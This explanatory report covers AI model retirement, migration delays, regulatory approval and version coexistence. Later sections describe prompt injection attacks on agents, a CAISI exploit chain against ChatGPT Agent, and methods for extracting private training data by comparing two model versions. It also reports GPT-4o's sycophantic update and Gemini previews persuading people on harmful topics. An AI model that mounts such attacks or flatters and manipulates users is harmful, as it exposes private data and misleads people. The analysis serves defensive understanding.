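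OpenAI's minimum notice periods have an exception for safety or compliance concerns, but the company sometimes seems to give less notice even without such concerns. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy promises six months' notice for generally available models.

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, including Claude 3 Opus. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice for the four retirements whose dates it announced in 2026. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, so customers can plan further ahead than the formal notice allows.

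Google has moved its shutdown dates in both directions. In December 2025 it gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a post on Google's forum, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a developer who ran the model in a live product asked which stable model would replace it, since the newer models were still previews. On 18 September 2026 Google told users that it had not deprecated the 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. On 2 November it announced that it would shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December.

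Since October 2026, Google has also automatically redirected requests for some retired models to a successor instead of letting them fail. For example, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and announced on 8 October that Gemini 3.8 Flash was answering all requests for it. Redirection can protect customers who miss the deadline from an outage, but it also moves them to a new model before they have tested it. Some programs may still fail. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't accept some settings that the older model did.

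The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates, for example, don't apply to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models to businesses separately, announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops giving new customers access one month before retirement.

Tursio needed about sixty days for its first migration, so a team that has never done one would have no time to spare with sixty days' notice. A team that already has its test questions and needs two weeks should manage easily if it starts when the notice arrives.

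### Migrations before and after the deadline

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used GitHub, a website where programmers store code, to study when developers switch models. Each saved change on GitHub, called a commit, has a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages from 2024 to September 2026 that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. A program then matched 5,139 of these to retirements listed by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, excluding changes that moved towards the retired model. Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

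Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 commits to check the matching. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the commits to be real migrations. Many of the rest just updated a list of models or some documentation.

False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw share of late migrations, 72%, was too low. As a simplified example, suppose 72 of 100 matches came after the shutdown and 70% of them were real, while only 40% of the 28 earlier ones were. Then about 50 real migrations came after the shutdown and 11 before it, so 82% were late. Kim corrected the share using the rates measured for each provider and also got 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

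The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late commits, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown, and 45% came more than three months after it.

A late migration doesn't always mean that an application was broken in the meantime. The two researchers classed 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a live application, which makes late repairs about a third of all migrations. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no failure mentioned, and 14% were tidying. Some of the "planned" changes may have followed failures that the programmer didn't mention, but others probably involved applications that nobody was using.

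Some failures were hard to notice. In 8% of the real migrations, the program caught the error and hid it, for instance by returning an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

#### Large and small changes

If dependence on the old model were the main cause of delay, applications that needed more work should have migrated later. Kim's data show no such pattern:

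| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added | Commits after shutdown (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Uses agents or tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Nearly four-fifths of the applications used only prompts. Their developers typically added six lines, yet they were late at least as often as developers who had to add hundreds. A six-line change could follow weeks of testing, but only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and only 8% of the commits changed a prompt. Most of these developers seem to have replaced one model name with another and done little else.

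Many projects, then, were more likely delayed because nobody was watching for the model's retirement. Several developers learned of it only when their requests began to fail. Kim points out that providers send their warnings to the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who has since left. In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit the program's source code because the model's name was written into it. Kim suggests keeping the name in a settings file instead.

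Owners of fine-tuned models have more reason to be slow to switch, because their fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. Some will soon be unable to repeat it with the same provider. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before it retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with their fine-tuned versions.

Some developers prepare for model retirements by adding an abstraction layer, a piece of software that lets an application call several providers' models in the same way. Only 3% of the migrations took place in code that already had one, and 70% of these were late, compared with 72% of those in code without one. Kim concludes that a layer reduces the work of migrating but doesn't make it happen on time. But the evidence that it reduces the work is weak. Developers who already had a layer added a median of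 20 lines, compared with 8 for those who neither had a layer nor added one. Applications with a layer may be larger, which would make the comparison unfair.

Popular projects were late as often as obscure ones. Experience also helped little. In the 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late commits was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22. Tursio's much faster second migration may therefore be due more to the procedure the company built than to a general tendency for developers to improve with experience.

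#### Does longer notice help?

Kim found that migrations were late much more often when the notice period was short. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of those migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, and 13% were late. In a statistical model of all the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, each doubling of the notice period cut the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. If 89% of migrations are late, the odds are about 8 to 1, so doubling the notice should reduce them to about 3 to 1, or 76%.

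The comparison with the Assistants API probably exaggerates the effect. The service shut down on 26 August 2026 and Kim's data end in September, so they cover only about the first month of late migrations. Across all the retirements, 27% of late migrations came within a month. If that also holds here, the final share for the Assistants API would be nearer 36%. That is still far below 89%, but part of the remaining gap may arise because, as Kim notes, developers had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which gave them more reason to plan ahead than if they had only needed to change a model's name.

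The other retirements give less support to the idea that longer notice reduces late migration. In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were late. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 114 days' notice, 98% were late, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which had 62 days. With only 13 retirements to compare, the overall correlation between notice and lateness could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A year's notice may well help, but there is little evidence that six months is reliably better than two.

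Firm deadlines at least prompt people to act. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. Google, by contrast, postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the number of migrations stayed nearly constant from February to July 2026, with no jump at either the original or the final shutdown date.

#### What the commits leave out

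Kim could study only public code, and only commits whose messages name the retired model. A company such as Verint, with private code and a team that manages migrations, wouldn't appear in the sample. Developers who moved early and mentioned only the new model are also missing, which makes migrations look later than they were. Leaving out abandoned projects that never moved has the opposite effect, making migrations look earlier. A commit can also be dated later than the actual move, because a developer may have stopped using the old model months before deleting its name from the code.

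The 82% figure is therefore a good estimate for public projects that recorded a migration, but not for businesses in general. It also describes migrations that a provider forced, and developers have even less reason to hurry when the old version stays available.

### Approval by a regulator

In some industries, a regulator may have to approve a better model before its owners can switch to it, even if they have already tested it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses scans. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counted 1,430 devices with AI that the agency had authorised by December 2025.

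A device can reach the market in three main ways. For a 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for devices with the highest risk.

All three were designed for products that change little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, and generally requires a new 510(k) or a supplement to the PMA when the maker needs to change it later. A device with a 510(k) needs a new one only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily meet the first condition, since even a more accurate version may miss some patients that the old one caught.

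Innolitics, a consultancy, found that the median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days for clearance. If every update took that long, a maker submitting them one after another could release only two or three a year. The figure covers all cleared AI devices, so reviews of updates may be shorter or longer. It also doesn't include the time makers spend testing and preparing applications.

#### Approving changes in advance

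The FDA lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, an idea it first proposed in 2019. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods the maker will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which.

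Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

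These are reasonable tests of accuracy, but a model could pass them and still have many negative flips, so a hospital would need to check the new version itself. An approved plan therefore shortens the third stage of a migration but not the second.

Few makers use the plans. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Innolitics counted 30 among the 295 devices cleared in 2025, or 10%. The two counts may cover different kinds of authorisation, so uptake may not have fallen, but it was low in both years. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity".

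Low uptake means that most makers who later want to retrain a model will have to consider whether they need a new application. It doesn't prove that approval is holding back hundreds of updates. Some makers may have no plans to retrain their models, and others may find it hard to describe, before a device is on sale, how they will want to change it.

#### Security patches

Separate rules cover security changes. Since 2016, FDA guidance has generally allowed makers to release routine cybersecurity updates and patches without prior agency review. A law passed in December 2022 added requirements for new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have a process for patching known vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and must patch critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

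These rules work well for a fault in ordinary code, such as an outdated software library, because the maker can usually fix it without affecting the device's diagnoses. They work less well for a flaw in the model's weights. Suppose an attacker could make a scan-reading model overlook a tumour by slightly altering the image. The maker might be able to fix this only by retraining the model, which could change the results for ordinary patients too. That would probably count as a change to the device's performance as well as its security, so the maker might have to apply for a new clearance before releasing the fix, unless it had already described such retraining in an approved plan.

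## Why old and new versions run side by side

Old and new versions of a model run side by side partly because customers migrate slowly. A provider that gives them time to move has to keep serving the old version until they do. Owners also run two versions deliberately, to test the new one or to keep the old one as a fallback, and some old copies keep running because nobody can switch them off.

### Five forms of coexistence

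| Form | Who uses the old version's answers | Purpose | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Everyone | Compare the new version without risk | Days or weeks |
| Canary release | Most users | Limit the damage if the new version is faulty | Hours to weeks |
| Pinned snapshots | Customers who call the old version by name | Protect applications from sudden changes | One to two and a half years |
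| Versions kept for attached users | People who prefer the old version | Satisfy users who would object to losing it | Months, sometimes with no end date |
| Copies outside the owner's control | Anyone who has one | None for the owner | No limit |

In **shadow running**, the new model receives the same requests as the old one, but nobody acts on its outputs. The time this takes depends on how rare the important cases are. If the invented bank wants to compare two versions on 300 confirmed frauds and confirms 20 a day, it needs 15 days. Shadow running can reveal negative flips and a shift in the scores, but not how people respond to the new answers, because nobody receives them.

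A **canary release** gives the new version a small share of real traffic, which can miss a rare fault. If a new chat model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000 and the canary covers 20,000 conversations, the expected number of dangerous answers is two, but the chance that none occurs is about e⁻², or 14%. The team also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a small number of ChatGPT users try a new version before launch. In April 2025 this test failed to stop an update that flattered people, because the users who tried it liked it.

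Pinned snapshots last much longer. OpenAI will retire the 6 August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, after 29 months. At retirement, the GPT-4.1 snapshot will have lasted 21 months and the first GPT-5 snapshot 16 months.

Some **old versions stay available after retirement** for users who are attached to them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its chat site can still use the model and developers can request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic does not promise to do this for other models. OpenAI gives organisations a more limited option. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, they can turn on selected older models for a transition period while they adapt their work.

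A model's owner cannot retire copies outside its control. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and anyone who downloaded them can run them indefinitely. Old versions can also remain on phones after an update is released, because some users are slow to install it.

Dependence on old outputs explains only some cases of old and new versions running side by side, mainly pinned snapshots and versions kept for users who are attached to them. Owners would still use shadow running and canary releases if every consumer could switch in a minute, and a downloaded copy may stay in use because nobody has thought about replacing it.

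### Silent replacement or pinning

A provider can replace a model by pointing an alias to a new snapshot. Every caller, including those who would never have migrated on their own, then gets both the improvements and the new errors on the same day, usually without knowing that anything has changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

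In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested five OpenAI models on detecting toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update, which gave 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them.

But only one of those ten updates was silent, when the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one. For that update, accuracy rose in five of the eight combinations and fell in three. The largest gain was from 79.9% to 86.2%. The largest loss was from 76.7% to 67.1%, so a developer with the wrong prompt could have lost almost ten points without changing anything.

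Aliases still change in this way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used a program to play chatbot users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers graded the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In another team's results from mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when called through OpenAI's programming interface (API). In the paper's own results from early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

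*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that both tests used a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the change. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company began updating GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which may be the cause. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, but it suggests that silent replacement can make applications safer without any work by their developers.

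Faults can spread just as quickly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update changed the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok for users of the social network X.

#### Whether fixed names stay fixed

Pinning protects a customer only if the provider does not change the snapshot. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the single letter "x" to language models at 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, the team reported a change only when the averages moved far beyond their usual range.

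Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, whose users might reasonably expect the hosted version to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, although at the other providers' average rate they would have had about seven. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the concern that the configuration behind a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 could change while the name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored that snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

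The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software or hardware. One hosting company, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly, but wouldn't say what it had changed. Customers can run the same check for about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, if the endpoint returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that answered returned them.

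#### The cost of each choice

A snapshot that stays fixed also keeps its faults. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often three successive versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people on harmful topics when asked to. The preview released on 6 May 2025 did so very often on extreme topics, against Google's own policy, while the June release did so much less. Google withdrew the earlier versions as it released new ones. If it had supported the May preview for a year, customers could have kept using the less safe version for that long.

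The better choice depends on how much harm the old version does and how many applications the new one would break. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model with a flaw that costs each of them $20 a day. A corrected version would break 50 of their applications. Each breakage costs $10,000 without warning, or $2,000 if the developer can prepare.

Silent replacement costs 50 × $10,000 = $500,000. Pinning costs 50 × $2,000 = $100,000, plus $20,000 for each day the businesses stay on the old version, so it is cheaper only if they move within 20 days on average. If the flaw cost each business $1 a day, they could take 400 days. This example leaves out the cost of testing, which would shorten both periods.

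A business that keeps using an old model version may not be the one harmed by its flaws. If a chat application gives its users harmful advice, the developer may lose nothing by keeping the old version for another year. A provider therefore has good reason to offer pinning for ordinary changes but end it early when a snapshot is dangerous, as OpenAI's notice policy allows.

### How many versions stay in service

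If a provider releases a new version every r months and supports each one for L months, the number in service is about

N = L / r

A provider that releases a version every three months and supports each one for 12 months has four supported versions at any time. If it releases twice as often without shortening support, it has eight. A provider with several product lines has to add up the versions in each.

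Anthropic's list of models in early December 2026 fits this formula fairly well. It shows 18 models still in service, six of them versions of Claude Opus. The earliest possible retirement dates for the five newest Opus versions are 57 days apart on average. Anthropic appears to set each date a year after release. If so, it has been releasing an Opus version about every two months and supporting each for at least 12 months, so the formula gives six.

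Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company doesn't keep every model in service because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Even if total traffic stays the same, each additional version needs its own copy of the weights loaded on expensive chips. A model that needs at least eight chips to run occupies all eight even on a day when only ten people use it. Engineers also have to keep each version working when they change the serving software.

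Some models cost more to keep available than others. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use GPT-4.5 because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

Faster releases therefore tend to shorten support periods. A provider that can afford to serve four versions at once has to cut support from 12 months to eight if it moves from a release every three months to one every two. Storing a retired model costs much less than serving it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make a retired one available again.

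### GPT-4o, from rollback to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Over the next year it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The last, the flattering update, started to reach users on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

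Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem but left the new weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI had kept that version, it could remove the fault before finding the cause, which it was still investigating on 2 May. That June it also rolled back a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring software had detected an increase in flagged content.

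Users resisted the next attempt to replace GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT for most users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, old conversations would switch automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent, although customers on the Team plan could keep using the older models. The next day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he was surprised OpenAI had retired the old models without notice at the same moment as it released the new one.

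Many users protested, some under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat reported that they valued GPT-4o's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness, and that its removal had disrupted people's work. OpenAI relented within a day, promising Plus subscribers that they could keep using GPT-4o while it monitored how many did, according to a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 August. The following week OpenAI made the model available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

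GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months, even though critics considered it unsafe. One OpenAI researcher publicly called it "insufficiently aligned". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the chat interface and found that GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. Not everyone who kept GPT-4o in August would necessarily have been safer with GPT-5, because the API version of GPT-5 also did badly in that month's tests. But by October GPT-5 was clearly better on this measure, and paying users could still choose GPT-4o.

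On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That figure somewhat understates people's attachment to GPT-4o, since only users with a paid plan could choose it, and even 0.1% of 100 million people would be 100,000.

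OpenAI gave business customers more time, letting them keep GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers lost the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on 16 February 2026, but they can use two dated snapshots from 2024 until 14 January 2027, 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT. The company says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown.

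Developers become attached to models too, often because their products depend on particular details. In a discussion active in November 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it has "a genuine behavioral replacement". In other discussions there, one user asks it to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter", and another worries that losing an image model will spoil a game's visual identity.

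### Different answers to the same question

While two versions are in service, the answer a person gets can depend on which version handles the request. In the earlier example, one version was right and the other wrong in 120 of 1,000 test cases. If a bank randomly sends half of its payments to each version, 12% of payments will get a right or wrong decision depending on which version handles them. The bank could block one customer's payment and approve an identical payment from another customer.

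Two services that use the same model name can also behave differently. In the tests for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface, and the chat version suggested that users seek help 40 times as often as the API version. OpenAI had presented the two as the same or nearly the same model, but the software around a model, such as its standing instructions, can change its behaviour. A safety test of one version through one channel may therefore be a poor guide to what people encounter elsewhere.

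A fraudster who notices differences between versions can look for the one that is easiest to fool. Someone with access to two versions may also be able to learn about the models' training data.

### What two versions can reveal about training data

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, showed how an attacker can recover text that an owner has added to a language model's training data. The attacker looks for phrases that the new model finds much more likely than the old one does. For a phrase made of tokens t₁, …, tₙ, the researchers define the differential score as

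DS = Σᵢ [P_new(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − P_old(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

where each P is the probability that a model gives to token tᵢ after the tokens before it. Suppose a phrase has five tokens, and the new model gives each a probability of 0.80 while the old one gives each 0.02. The score is 5 × 0.78 = 3.9, close to the maximum of 5. A phrase that both models find equally likely scores about 0. The attacker doesn't have to guess whole phrases, because a search program can build them one token at a time, keeping the candidates with the highest scores.

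In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with an additional 940 messages from an online discussion group about Middle Eastern politics. They then searched for phrases starting with "Turkey" using both models, and the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane". That phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they searched with only the updated model, the phrase wasn't in the top 10,000 results.

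*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) tests an attack on models that classify images and other data. The attacker sends the same 100 examples to a model before and after an update and records how the output probabilities change. To learn how to interpret these changes, the attacker first builds a similar model and updates it 10,000 times with known data. When the real update consisted of a single picture from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories, the attack identified the picture's category 96% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

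The attack worked less well on larger updates. When an update used 100 new pictures, the attack named the most common category correctly 29% of the time. The setting also favoured the attacker, who knew the model's design and had data similar to its training data, although the researchers report that an attacker doesn't need all of this knowledge. They describe the experiment as a simplified step towards real conditions.

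Salem and colleagues' attack can use answers that the attacker saved from the old model before the update, so it works even if the two versions never run at the same time. Replacing a model without notice doesn't protect against an attacker who has already saved those answers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' search needs access to both models because it uses the results of each query to choose the next. A long overlap between versions gives the attacker more time to run this search.

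The same comparison can expose data that someone has asked a company to delete. European privacy law gives people a right to request deletion, and the company may comply by retraining its model without the data. An attacker with both versions can then search for phrases that have become less likely, which may reveal what the person wanted removed. Fine-tuning creates a similar risk. If a company trains a public model further on its private emails, anyone who can query the result can compare it with the original.

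Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that mixing more public text into an update did little to hide the private text. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, reduced the leak but made the model less useful and training more expensive. They found that returning only some of the model's probabilities was more promising. Most hosted language models appear to return none, as was the case for 77% of OpenRouter endpoints. Withholding probabilities doesn't protect models with published weights, because anyone who has downloaded both versions can compute every probability, even after the owner withdraws the old one.

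## Why a flaw in a model is harder to patch than a software bug

The argument from dependence relies on premise 4, that some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the model. If owners could fix every flaw without changing the model, slow migration by consumers would matter little for security. How many flaws require a new model depends on where the fix has to be made.

### Four places to fix a flaw

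A model's owner can change the serving software, the filters and instructions around the model, the weights, or the data that produced the weights. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large hosted language model.

| Where the fix lies | Time to make it | Does it remove the flaw? | Do consumers have to migrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Hours to weeks | Usually | No |
| Filters and instructions | Hours to weeks | No, but it makes the flaw harder to exploit | No, though some outputs change |
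| Weights, through further training | Weeks to months | Often only in part | Yes, if they have pinned a snapshot |
| Training data, followed by retraining | Months | Yes, if the data caused it and the owner finds all of the bad data | Yes, if they have pinned a snapshot |

A flaw in the software that serves a model can be patched like any other software bug. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from July 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. Other protections seemed at first to make these flaws useless to an attacker, but when CAISI combined the two vulnerabilities with a way of misleading the model, the attack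 worked about half the time.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report but doesn't say which links in the chain it changed. Repairing the two software bugs would have stopped this attack, even if the model was still just as easy to mislead.

Filters and instructions are also quick to change. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI reduced the problem by rewriting the model's standing instructions before it restored the old weights. But these measures can be easy to get around. If the bank in the example adds a rule to hold payments that resemble the fraudster's pattern, the fraudster only has to find a variation the rule doesn't cover.

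Developers can try to fix a flaw by training the model further, which changes its weights. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a fix for the agent in the Atlas web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to search for text that would mislead the agent, and rewarded it when it succeeded. When this automated attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent's model to resist it and released the new version to all Atlas users.

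OpenAI controls both the model and the browser that uses it, so nobody had to migrate. A fix in the weights can reach everyone quickly if the provider owns the only product that uses the model. Developers who have pinned a snapshot in their own products get such a fix only when they move to a newer snapshot.

Some flaws come from the training data, for example when a model has memorised private text or someone has planted misleading examples. The owner can remove the data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining might take minutes for the bank's logistic regression, though testing the result would take longer. For a large language model, it is a major project, and the new model may differ from the old one in many other ways.

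### How model flaws differ from software bugs

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) identified four ways that flaws in machine learning models tend to differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities.

Patches for models are harder to make than patches for software. A software vulnerability usually comes from a programming mistake, which a small change in one place can correct. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is rarely a single mistake to correct. For example, an attacker can fool an image classifier by adding a faint pattern to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness trained on over a billion additional images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet attacks of the same kind still worked more than half the time.

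Retraining can also cost too much. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 that it could have fixed by correcting the dataset and training again, but it decided the bug wasn't serious enough to justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

As a result, many models stay vulnerable in ways their vendors know about. Patching can be costly and reduce accuracy, and Lohn and Hoffman also point to early evidence that a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture might make it easier for them to make one appear where there is none. Sometimes the best decision may be not to install the patch. Users of an unpatched model take on the risk, which Lohn and Hoffman compare to running software that its maker no longer supports, like the old Windows XP systems that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to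 the WannaCry attack in 2017.

A flaw may also be specific to one user. If a phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, a picture that fools one phone may fail on another. Security teams normally find vulnerable machines by checking which software version each one runs, and confirm that a patch is genuine by comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one. Neither check is much use for a model that has adapted to its user.

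Finally, published attacks on models tended to be less useful to real attackers than published attacks on software. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from a recognition system in most pictures, but the disguise fails if the system recognizes the launcher in a single frame from a bad angle.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded that users would have to take over more of the security work from vendors. They recommended that people who report a flaw prioritize mitigations over patches and tell both users and the vendor about it.

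### What has changed since 2022

The cost of retraining is now a weaker reason why model flaws are hard to patch. The Atlas update shows that a developer can train a finished model further against a new class of attack without starting again from the raw data. Lohn and Hoffman's point about user-specific flaws also applies less to hosted language models, because all customers who call the same snapshot use the same weights. A flaw in those weights affects every customer, but the provider has only one set to correct.

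Their prediction that many flaws would never go away has held up better. In prompt injection, for example, a language model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this flaw may never have a complete fix.

The title refers to SQL injection, an older flaw in websites where a visitor could type text into a form and the database would run it as a command. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

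A language model does not separate instructions from data. Suppose a recruitment program sends it an instruction to assess job applications, followed by the applications themselves. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the applications as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these methods only make it less likely that the model will follow an instruction written in an application. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

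OpenAI also considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though its results have improved. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in outside content such as a web page.

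If 97.13% is the share of attacks that the model resists, an attacker who makes n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9713ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would pass 50% at 24 attempts and reach about 95% at 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures and choose a better attack.

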